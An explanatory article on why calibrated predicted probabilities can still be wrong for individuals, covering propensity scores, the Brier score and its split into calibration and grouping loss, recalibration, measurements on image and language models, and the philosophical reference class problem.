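# Calibrated propensity scores and the correct specification of conditional event probabilities

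## What does it mean for a predicted probability to be correct?

A conditional event probability is the probability that an event happens given a set of observed facts, such as the chance that it rains tomorrow given today's air pressure, or that a patient develops heart disease within ten years given age, blood pressure and smoking. Models that output such probabilities are common in medicine, weather forecasting, lending and economics. Riley and colleagues estimate in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that thousands of new models are published each year in medicine alone. QRISK3, a well-known example, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors in the United Kingdom use it when they advise patients on lifestyle or statins.

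A model is correctly specified if each probability it gives equals the true probability for cases with the same observed facts. Calibration is a weaker standard, which requires the probabilities to be right only on average. Among all the cases to which a calibrated model gives 30%, the event happens 30% of the time, though the true probability may be 20% for some of those cases and 40% for others.

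The difference matters in practice for the propensity score, the probability that a person receives a treatment given that person's observed traits. People who take a drug or join a training programme usually already differ from those who do not, so a plain comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the treatment with these earlier differences. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that, if treatment is unrelated to people's potential outcomes once the observed traits are held fixed, researchers can remove this bias by adjusting for the propensity score alone, because the score balances the traits between the groups. *Specification Tests for the Propensity Score* (Sant'Anna and Song, 2019) explains that researchers rarely know the score and have to estimate it, usually with a simple model, and that a wrong model can lead to misleading estimates of the treatment's effect.

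### Probabilities and information sets

Let D equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let X stand for everything observed about a case. The true conditional probability is

p(X) = P(D = 1 | X).

The true conditional probability p(X) can naturally be read as a frequency. Among a very large number of cases with identical X, it is the share in which the event happens. We cannot observe p(X) for a single case. As Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, each patient either has the event or does not, and the underlying risk stays hidden.

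The facts to the right of the bar in a conditional probability form the information set, and a predicted probability is correct only relative to that set. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, use the term broadly to include the data, expertise, theories and assumptions behind a forecast. They call a forecast "ideal" if it matches the true conditional distribution given that information. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of a fair die, where each face has probability 1/6 for someone who has measured nothing, but the result would be certain for someone who could measure the die's starting position and every movement.

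In an invented population, the probability that a patient receives a treatment (D = 1) varies with two yes/no facts in the patient's records. Fact A might be that the symptoms are severe, and fact B that the patient has been in hospital before. The four combinations of A and B are equally common. Doctors give the treatment to 20% of patients with neither fact, 40% of those with only B, 60% of those with only A, and 80% of those with both.

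A patient with A but not B has a 0.6 probability of treatment given both facts. Given only that A is present, the probability is 0.7, because half the patients with A also have B, and 0.7 is the average of 0.6 and 0.8. Given only that B is absent, it is 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. Given neither fact, it is 0.5, the treatment rate in the whole population. All four probabilities are correct for this patient, each relative to its own information set.

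### Correct specification

A model takes X and returns an output q(X). A fixed model is correctly specified when q(X) = p(X) for almost every X, meaning that the values of X where they differ together have probability zero. In the invented population, with A and B observed, a model is correctly specified only if all four of its predicted probabilities are right, so a model whose errors cancel on average is still misspecified.

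Researchers seldom start from one fixed model, though. They choose a family of models and use data to pick a member. For a yes/no event the usual family is logistic regression,

q(X) = exp(α + β·X) / (1 + exp(α + β·X)),

where α and β are numbers that the researcher estimates. The formula is easier to grasp in terms of odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence: each yes/no trait multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other traits are. A family is correctly specified if some member of it equals p(X).

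Logistic regression on A and B passes this test in the invented population. The odds of treatment for the four types are 1/4, 2/3, 3/2 and 4. Having A multiplies the odds by 6 with or without B, and having B multiplies them by 8/3 with or without A. This pattern comes from the round numbers chosen for the example, and real doctors' decisions need not follow it.

Suppose instead that a researcher has recorded both facts but uses a model that gives them equal weight, like a checklist that counts ticks. The model has the wrong functional form because it must give the same probability to A-only and B-only patients, whose true probabilities differ. With unlimited data, the fitted model outputs 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which is correct for patients with neither or both facts and off by 0.1 for A-only and B-only patients.

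Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, shows that the usual estimates approach a "least false" parameter as the sample grows. This parameter belongs to the member of the family with the smallest average distance from p(X), where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average is over the cases that the researcher samples, so two laboratories that study the same phenomenon but sample it differently will be estimating different numbers. If A-only patients outnumbered B-only patients in the example, their shared output would be above 0.5. A correctly specified family does not have this problem, but Hjort suspects that exactly true logistic equations exist only in statisticians' computer simulations.

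Omitting a variable is a separate fault, but only if the information set includes that variable. For example, a model that uses only A predicts 0.3 for patients without A and 0.7 for patients with it. These are exactly the treatment rates in the two groups, so the model is correctly specified given A. Given both A and B, however, its prediction is off by 0.1 for every patient.

Two models can be equally well calibrated and still give the same patient different risks, as seems to happen with QRISK3. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* used the records of 3.6 million patients at 392 sites to compare QRISK3 with a model that had the same predictors but also allowed for unmeasured differences between sites. The two models were equivalent in calibration. But for patients whose QRISK3 risk was 10%, the second model's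 predictions had a 95% range of 7.2% to 13.7%, and random variability explained only a small part of that spread.

Finite data also adds estimation noise. If the true probability for some type of patient is 0.2, the observed share among 100 such patients has a standard error of 0.04, so an estimate of 0.15 or 0.25 would be unsurprising. With 10,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.004. Riley and colleagues complain that most clinical models output a single risk without indicating this uncertainty.

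Larger samples reduce noise but don't fix the other two faults. With more data, the equal-weights model gets closer to 0.5 for patients whose true probability is 0.4 or 0.6, and a model fitted on A alone gets closer to 0.3 and 0.7. Flexible methods such as neural networks help with functional form, because they can approximate almost any function. Gruber and colleagues warn against concluding that the structure of the model then stops mattering. That conclusion assumes that the data contain all the relevant variables, measured without error, and in many applications they do not.

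### Calibration

Since nobody sees p(X), nobody can compare a model with it case by case. What anyone with enough data can do is group cases by the model's output and count events. A model is calibrated if

P(D = 1 | q(X) = q) = q

for every value q that it outputs. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the familiar example of a weather forecaster: if we collect all the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain, about seven in ten of them should turn out wet. The condition covers all the different X that lead to the same output at once, and so it constrains their average and no individual one of them.

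The left-hand side of the equation, as a function of q, is the calibration curve. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, where output and frequency are equal. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) plot an estimate of the curve in what forecasters call a reliability diagram. Where the curve is below the diagonal, the forecast probabilities are too high.

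The coarse model has a useful counterpart in an overconfident model, which uses both facts but gives outputs that are too extreme at the two ends:

| Type of patient | True probability given A and B | Coarse model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The overconfident model is miscalibrated because 20% of the patients with an output of 0.1 receive the treatment, as do 80% of those with an output of 0.9. But each output still corresponds to only one type of patient, so replacing 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.9 with 0.8 makes the model correct.

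The coarse model is calibrated. Half the patients with an output of 0.3 have neither fact and half have B only, so their treatment rate is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3. Among patients with an output of 0.7, the rate is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.7. Both points lie on the diagonal of a reliability diagram, so the diagram would not reveal the differences within each group. Relabelling the outputs cannot separate the two types of patient at 0.3, because any new value would apply to both. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this defect, called grouping loss, in *Beyond Calibration*.

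The coarse model is calibrated because any forecast that is ideal relative to some information set is calibrated, as Gneiting and Resin (2021) note in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. If each output is the true event probability given some information, then the cases that share an output also share that probability, so the event must happen among them at that rate. Giving every patient 0.5 would also be calibrated, since 0.5 is the correct probability given no information about the patient.

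Gneiting and Resin also state the converse, that a calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information contained in the forecast itself. Calibration is therefore a weak requirement. The coarse model's 0.3 is the right probability for someone who has only the model's output, but not for someone who also has the patient's file. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, likewise treat calibration as relative to the information that remains when a model compresses X into one number.

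### The Brier score

A different tool measures how close the outputs come to the true probabilities. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average over cases of (q − D)², the squared difference between the output and what happened. Lower is better. (Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2. Half of it, which is the version used here, now commonly goes by the same name, according to Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*.)

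Its main attraction is that, in expectation, no output does better than the true probability. Take one case with true probability p and output q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The choice of q affects only the term (q − p)², and that term is zero exactly when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, give the version averaged over the population:

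E[(D − q(X))²] = E[(q(X) − p(X))²] + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))].

The last term comes from chance and is the same for every model that uses X. Because of it, a perfect model does not score 0, contrary to the first misconception that Hoessly corrects. In a simulation with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.167. A Brier score alone therefore gives little idea of how good a model is, but differences between models' scores on the same population are easier to interpret.

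In the invented population the chance term averages 0.20, so a model that outputs the true probabilities given A and B scores 0.20. The coarse model is off by 0.1 for everyone, which adds 0.01 and gives 0.21. A model that outputs 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that, in general, a correct forecast given more information never has a worse expected score than a correct forecast given less, and has a better one unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged.

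The overconfident model is off by 0.1 for only half the patients, so it scores 0.205, better than the calibrated coarse model despite being miscalibrated. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reports a much larger conflict between calibration and score in seven image classifiers on a benchmark with 100 categories. One recalibration method, which sorts the outputs for each category into bins and replaces them with the frequency observed in each bin, cut the average calibration error from 0.039 to 0.003 (on a scale multiplied by 100). But the Brier score more than doubled, and the share of images labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

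## Can a model be calibrated and still give the wrong probabilities?

Yes, the coarse model is calibrated, yet its prediction is off by 0.1 for every patient. Even so, people often treat being calibrated and giving the true probabilities as the same property. Perez-Lebel and colleagues collect passages from four publications, most of them well cited, that don't clearly distinguish the two.

### From the right average to the right probability

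A minimal requirement for predicted probabilities is that their average equal the overall frequency of the event, E[q(X)] = P(D = 1), which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call global balance. A modeller can easily achieve it by shifting all the outputs up or down until the average fits. The overconfident model is miscalibrated even though it has global balance without any shifting, since its outputs of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.5, the treatment rate in the population.

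Calibration makes the same demand at each output separately. Among the cases with output q, the event happens at a rate equal to the average of those cases' true probabilities. If c(q) stands for the height of the calibration curve at q, then

c(q) = P(D = 1 | q(X) = q) = E[p(X) | q(X) = q].

A calibrated model has c(q) = q, so the average of p(X) among the cases with output q is q, and global balance follows. A calibrated forecast is also ideal relative to its own information, because this average is the correct probability for someone who knows only the output.

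Correct specification is stronger still, because it does not allow errors to cancel out among patients given the same predicted probability. The coarse model is not correctly specified, even though it puts every patient on the correct side of 50% and its yes/no predictions would therefore be as accurate as those based on the true probabilities.

Statisticians have proposed many other notions of calibration, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows which ones imply which others. For a yes/no event, most of the stronger notions are equivalent to calibration as defined here. All the notions compared there depend only on the forecast and the outcome. Correct specification also involves X, so no record of past forecasts and outcomes, however long, can establish it.

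Machine-learning researchers often check a weaker property, confidence calibration, which concerns only the probability a model gives to its own predicted answer. Suppose a model outputs 0.3 for patients with neither fact, 0.4 for B only, 0.7 for A only and 0.8 for both. For patients with neither fact, it predicts "no treatment" with 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time. For A-only patients, it predicts "treatment" with 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Across these two groups it is right 70% of the time, and its other two outputs are exactly right, so the model is confidence calibrated. Yet its outputs average 0.55 in a population where half the patients receive the treatment, so it lacks even global balance. With three possible answers the failure can be worse. Resin, Yang and Gneiting give an example in which the forecast is 40%, 30% and 30% but the true probabilities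 are 40%, 50% and 10%. The 40% is right, but the second answer is more likely.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

Comparing two calibrated models can reveal errors that checking each model's calibration misses. Suppose the example also includes a model that uses only fact B. It gives 0.4 to patients without B and 0.6 to patients with B. These are the true treatment rates in those two groups, so this model is calibrated, as the coarse model is. The patients to whom the coarse model gives 0.3 and the second model gives 0.4 have neither fact. Only 20% of them receive the treatment, so both models overestimate their probability of treatment.

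Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster cross-ideal if the forecast equals the event probability given everything that all the forecasters know. A cross-ideal forecaster must therefore have all the relevant information that the others have. Cross-calibration is the version that an outsider can check, since it requires a forecast to remain calibrated whatever the other forecasters predict. In the example, a model with the correct probabilities given A and B is cross-calibrated with respect to the coarse model and its rival, but those two are not cross-calibrated with respect to each other. Cross-calibration does not guarantee correct specification, because comparing two forecasters who both ignore fact B cannot reveal the omission.

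In 2008 Feinberg and Stewart proposed a test that compares several forecasters of the same yes/no events. In each period, every forecaster says which of several equal intervals between 0 and 1 contains the event's probability. The tester groups the periods by the combination of intervals named. For each combination that keeps recurring, the tester checks whether the event's frequency falls in the interval a given forecaster named. A forecaster who knows the true process passes with probability one, whatever the others do, but this guarantee applies to infinitely long records. Two forecasters and five intervals give 25 combinations, some of which hardly ever occur. In Strähl and Ziegel's simulations, a forecaster who always named the correct interval passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 periods, 33% with 100,000 and 85% with a million.

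### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score measures distance from the truth, and a little algebra shows how much of that distance a calibration check can see. Write c for the calibration curve at the model's output, and insert c and p between q and D:

q − D = (q − c) + (c − p) + (p − D).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products that contain p − D average to zero, because q, c and p are all fixed once X is known and D then averages p. The remaining product, (q − c)(c − p), also averages to zero. Among cases that share an output, q and c are fixed, and p averages c. What is left is

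E[(D − q)²] = E[(q − c)²] + E[(c − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)].

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The first two add up to the average squared distance between the output and the true probability. Tasche (2021) proves the formula in *Calibrating sufficiently* for any two information sets where one contains the other. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado extend it to every proper score. With the logarithmic score, the grouping loss is the amount of information about D that X still carries once the output is known.

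Here is the split for several models of the invented population:

| Model | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities given A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 0.005 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| Equal weights for A and B | 0 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

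The overconfident model ties with the equal-weights model, whose error is of the other kind.

How the loss divides into grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on the information available. If a doctor's records contain only fact A, the coarse model's grouping loss is zero and the whole 0.21 is irreducible.

Meteorologists have used an older split since the 1970s, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) generalises it to all types of forecast. It starts from the event's own uncertainty, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, subtracts the resolution, which is the variance of c across cases, and adds the calibration loss. This gives 0.25 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.21 for the coarse model and 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.205 for the overconfident model. This split is much easier to estimate because every term needs only outputs and outcomes, but it does not separate grouping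 loss from irreducible loss. From the coarse model's record alone, an analyst can tell that a loss of 0.21 remains after perfect calibration, but not that using fact B would remove 0.01 of it.

Pohle's application shows why checking calibration alone is not enough to evaluate forecasts. Average forecasts of American inflation and growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters showed no signs of miscalibration, but they were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle attributes this drop in accuracy to a loss of resolution.

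### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration, which replaces each output q with an estimate of c(q), can remove the calibration loss but not the grouping loss. It therefore fully corrects the overconfident model but leaves the coarse model unchanged. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time. All its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Recalibrating the 90% to 80% lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. If the question shows whether it involves converting between minutes and hours, the remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss.

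Grouping loss is zero exactly when the model's output is sufficient, meaning that X adds nothing to the prediction of D once the output is known. A single number can be sufficient, since the true probability p(X) is, but it is hard to find one without already knowing p(X). Tasche considers the common practice of building a score first and calibrating it afterwards. This is much easier than estimating p(X) directly, because calibration is a regression on a single variable, but it may lose accuracy unless the score ranks cases in the same order as p(X).

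A score can have zero grouping loss even if it ranks patients in the wrong order, because, as *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out, any score that is one-to-one in X has zero grouping loss. Suppose a model outputs 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 for patients with neither fact, B only, A only and both, so the values for B only and A only are swapped. It scores 0.22, which is worse than the coarse model, but full recalibration would swap the two values back and bring the score to 0.20.

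Many recalibration methods could not do this, because they preserve the order of the outputs. This restriction is useful because users often rely on the ranking, for instance to treat the highest-risk patients first. At best, an order-preserving method gives both middle types 0.5 here, for a score of 0.205. Dey, Kumar and colleagues call the extra 0.005 a pooling gap. The pooled model is calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal the gap.

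Averaging models raises the opposite problem. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that the average of calibrated models is generally not calibrated. Averaging the coarse model and its rival gives the four types probabilities of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, which are much too close to 0.5, and the average's Brier score of 0.2125 is slightly worse than the coarse model's. But because the four outputs are distinct, the average has no grouping loss, and recalibrating it recovers the true probabilities.

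Finite data limits how many distinct outputs a model can usefully have, because each one needs enough cases to estimate its event frequency. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with decision trees, which divide cases into groups and use each group's event frequency as the output. In its toy example, a tree with a single group has no calibration loss, a grouping loss of 0.15 and an expected score of 0.50. A finer tree lowers the grouping loss only to 0.12 but raises the calibration loss to 0.29, which worsens the expected score to 0.75. The grouping loss falls so little partly because small groups often end up with the same frequency, and cases with the same output count as one group.

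### Estimating grouping loss from data

Grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among cases that share an output, averaged over outputs:

grouping loss = E[Var(p(X) | q(X))].

Nobody can compute this variance directly because p(X) is unobserved, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to bound it from below. They divide the cases with a given output into regions according to X. The variance of p(X) among these cases is the variance between the regions' average probabilities plus the average variance within the regions. The between-region part depends only on event frequencies, which can be estimated from data. The within-region part is unknown but cannot be negative, so the between-region part is a lower bound.

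Among the patients the coarse model scores at 0.3, a split by fact B gives regions with event rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The variance between them is 0.01, which is the whole grouping loss. A split by the day of the week patients were born would give a rate of 0.3 in every region and a bound of zero, although the loss is still 0.01. Because the bound depends on the choice of regions, Perez-Lebel and colleagues let a decision tree choose them on one part of the data, and they measure the event frequencies on the other part so that chance patterns do not inflate the result.

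Even with fixed regions, observed frequencies differ by chance when the true rates are equal. Suppose 100 patients with a score of 0.3 are divided into ten regions of ten, and the true event rate is 0.3 in every region. The expected variance between the ten observed frequencies is 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100, or about 0.019, nearly twice the coarse model's true grouping loss. The estimator calculates this sampling variance from the regions' observed frequencies and sizes, then subtracts it.

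Most models output a continuous range of values, so few cases share exactly the same one, and researchers sort the outputs into bins. Binning biases the estimated calibration loss downward and the estimated grouping loss upward. For example, the overconfident model's outputs can be split into two bins, below and above 0.5. The lower bin contains the outputs 0.1 and 0.4, with an average of 0.25 and an event frequency of 0.3. The upper bin has an average output of 0.75 and an event frequency of 0.7. The calibration loss now appears to be 0.0025, half its true value, because errors inside a bin partly cancel. The grouping loss is actually zero but appears to be 0.01, because each bin combines patients who have different probabilities and received different outputs from the model.

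Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning inflates the grouping loss by the variance of the calibration curve within the bins. To correct for this, they estimate the curve with a smooth regression and subtract its within-bin variance. For a calibrated model, the inflation is at most 1/(4N²) with N equal-width bins, or about 0.001 with 15 bins. This bound does not apply to badly miscalibrated models.

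They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities and so could compute the true grouping loss. With enough regions, the corrected bound came close to the true loss, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high. The method failed when some regions contained fewer than two cases. They recommend about 15 bins and regions of about a dozen cases.

A large bound proves that the model's probabilities are wrong for identifiable groups of cases. The probabilities can still be wrong when the bound is near zero, because the tree may have missed the regions where the errors occur.

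### Measurements on vision and language models

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the estimator to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-R, 30,000 images that show the same kinds of object as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. Because there were too few images per class to examine every class probability, they looked at the model's confidence in its predicted class. They also tested BART, a language model that had to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, on five topics from its training and five new ones. Some of their results:

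| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, lower bound | The same bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
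| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration cut the calibration loss of every image classifier to 0.001 or less and left the grouping loss nearly unchanged, as the theory predicts. ConvNeXt Tiny and ViT B-16 are almost equally accurate, but ViT has the larger calibration loss before recalibration, so comparing them on calibration would favour ConvNeXt. After recalibration, ViT is better on both counts. AlexNet's low bound is probably not a sign of quality, because the decision tree splits on each network's internal representation of the images, and a weak network's representation may contain little to split on.

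On ordinary ImageNet photographs, no classifier had a bound above 0.003. The problem appeared when the test images differed from the training images, and the regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it was. Classifiers did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery and tattoos, so images with the same confidence level had quite different chances of being classified correctly. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that such differences do not always change a decision, and are most likely to when the recalibrated probability is close to the decision threshold.

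In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of thousands of people and derived a confidence score from how consistent its repeated answers were. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The bound on the grouping loss for these questions was only 0.21, against a calibration loss of 1.34 (both multiplied by 100), so a small average can hide a large failure in some groups. When the researchers instead asked a model to state its confidence, miscalibration was a far bigger problem than grouping loss. For LLaMA-7B on the same questions, the calibration loss was 60.4 and the bound on the grouping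 loss was 1.61. Recalibrating each subgroup separately improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss. Multicalibration extends this approach to large collections of overlapping subgroups.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues measured more directly what a single confidence score leaves out. They trained predictors of whether a language model's answer was correct, using the model's internal states and answer probabilities, and compared them with versions reduced to an order-preserving function of the original score. They tested four small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,270 yes/no reading questions and 1,172 school science questions. On the reading questions, the full predictor had a lower Brier score than its reduced version for all four models, by 0.012 to 0.017. On the science questions, the difference was clear for only one model. In six of the eight comparisons, they could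 not establish that internal states improved a predictor that already used the probabilities of all the answer choices and which one the model chose.

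## Does a single case have one true probability?

Grouping loss and the Brier score both measure a model against the true probability p(X). But p(X) depends on what X includes, so each patient in the invented population has several probabilities, each correct relative to its own information set. None of these is obviously the patient's own probability.

### The reference class problem

John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Each person has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and the same event happens at different rates in these classes. In Venn's hypothetical example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, yet they support opposite advice for an English person with tuberculosis. Philosophers now call this the reference class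 problem.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates the question with a 2013 newspaper article in which Angelina Jolie explained her preventive double mastectomy and wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure seems to come from a genetic-testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. It described a group of carriers, and Jolie also belonged to many other groups. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid medical prediction methods can give one person very different risks because they use different risk factors.

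Using the narrowest class, the people who match the patient on everything known, doesn't solve the problem because that class soon contains only the patient. Sometimes there are also two relevant classes and neither contains the other. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be estimated from his failure rate in other exams or from other students' failure rate in statistics. A better estimate would account for both Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty, but it is far from obvious how to combine them.

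Many writers have thought the reference class problem arises only if probability is defined as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. His partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that every probability is of an event given a condition. This removes the need to ask which of a patient's probabilities is the real one, but a doctor still has to decide which condition to use.

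### Nested information sets

When one information set contains another, an exact rule connects the probabilities based on them: the coarser probability is the average of the finer ones among the cases that look alike on the coarser information. For the two facts in the example,

P(D = 1 | A) = E[P(D = 1 | A, B) | A].

Among patients without A, the coarse model's 0.3 is the average of 0.2 for those without B and 0.4 for those with B. For a patient with B but not A, 0.3 is therefore correct given only the absence of A, and 0.4 is correct given the presence of B as well. A doctor who starts at 0.3 and then checks for B will move to 0.2 or 0.4, and the expected change is zero.

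This rule does not hold for information sets that are not nested. Patients with neither fact get 0.3 from the coarse model and 0.4 from the rival model that uses only B. Their probability given that they have neither is 0.2, but nobody could work that out from the two models alone. The models would give the same outputs if the probabilities for neither, B only, A only and both were 0.35, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.95, and each would still be correct on its own information.

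If a patient's estimated probability approached a final value as more details about the patient were included, that value would be a good candidate for the patient's true probability. Dawid calls it the "deep" risk and sees little reason to believe it exists. Evidence for it would be hard to collect, since fewer people match the patient with each added detail. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the molecules of the thumb, the coin and the air might make the result perfectly predictable, and the probability would then be 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody who speaks of a coin's probability has that much detail in mind, but admits that any earlier stopping point is vague.

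### Probability as a feature of the world

Some philosophers hold that one of these probabilities is special because it describes the situation itself rather than anyone's knowledge of it. Karl Popper proposed in 1959 that a coin toss has a propensity to land heads, much as a lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill. On this view, a model is correctly specified if its outputs equal the patients' propensities. That is more demanding than q(X) = p(X), unless X includes everything the propensity depends on. If fact B influences the doctors, the coarse model is misspecified even if the researcher never recorded B.

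The reference class problem returns here as the question of which circumstances define the propensity. *The propensity theory* (2007) proposes to solve it by restating the theory using Judea Pearl's approach to causality. Even if causes settle the question in principle, a researcher would have to know and record all of them.

Data on outcomes cannot confirm a propensity either. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, half the days, chosen at random before time began, have a 100% chance of rain, and the rest have no chance. A weather record would look the same in both worlds. Likewise, the 40% treatment rate among patients with only B could mean that each of them has a 0.4 chance of treatment, or that treatment is certain for 40% of them and impossible for the others.

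### Probability relative to information

The definition of correct specification used so far avoids this difficulty, because p(X) is only the event's frequency among cases with the same X. Once a researcher has fixed X and the population, q(X) either equals p(X) or does not, whether or not the world is deterministic. The coarse model is correctly specified given A but misspecified given A and B, and neither verdict is more real than the other.

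The weak point is that a detailed X may never occur twice, so there is no frequency to observe. Dawid therefore works in the other direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts on groups. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives 50% is calibrated, but fails on the odd-numbered days alone, when it always rains or never does. Dawid calls forecasts valid relative to an information base if they use only that information and agree with the event's frequency in every group that someone could pick out with it. (A weaker requirement, outcome indistinguishability, is that a chosen set of tests cannot tell the model's simulated outcomes from real ones.)

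Any two forecasters who are valid relative to the same information must agree more and more closely as the record grows. Group frequencies therefore nearly determine individual probabilities, but only in the limit. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and remain valid, so no single patient's probability is ever settled. No one can fully check validity either. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) makes the related point that finite data cannot verify a requirement covering every possible way of dividing up the cases.

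### Probability as degree of belief

A probability can also express how strongly a particular person believes something, as measured by the odds at which that person would bet. Such beliefs are coherent if no combination of those bets guarantees the person a loss. On this view there is no unknown true probability for a model to match, so "correctly specified" needs another meaning, which Bruno de Finetti's 1937 work makes possible. If a doctor thinks the order in which similar patients arrive is irrelevant, coherence requires the doctor to believe that their treatment rate will settle at some long-run value and, on learning that value, to use it as each patient's probability of treatment. The doctor would then call a model correct for patients with only B if its output equals their long-run rate. This is the same number as on the information view, but here it depends on the doctor having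 no reason to tell the patients apart.

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) showed that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Each evening, the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing what happened on all earlier days. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the difference between tomorrow's outcome (1 or 0) and the forecast has an expected value of zero. The forecaster must therefore be certain that these differences average out to zero over a long run. The same holds for any infinite selection of days, such as those with a forecast near 30%, provided that the choice of each day does not depend on its outcome.

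Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast. The sensible response is to lower the next 30% forecast to 20%. But the forecaster already used the whole record to arrive at 30%, so changing it is incoherent. The forecaster has also given probability zero to miscalibration, which is plainly possible, and this violates the principle that Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own beliefs as they would a statistical system, and modify or replace them when the data strongly contradict them, even if doing so is incoherent.

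In a comment on the article, Joseph Kadane called the theorem reasonable because it concerns what a forecaster expects to have learned in the infinitely far future. No finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. The theorem also assumes that forecasters can write down in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, which Kadane thought beyond human ability. A forecaster's certainty of being calibrated also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that an assessor who never learns the outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent.

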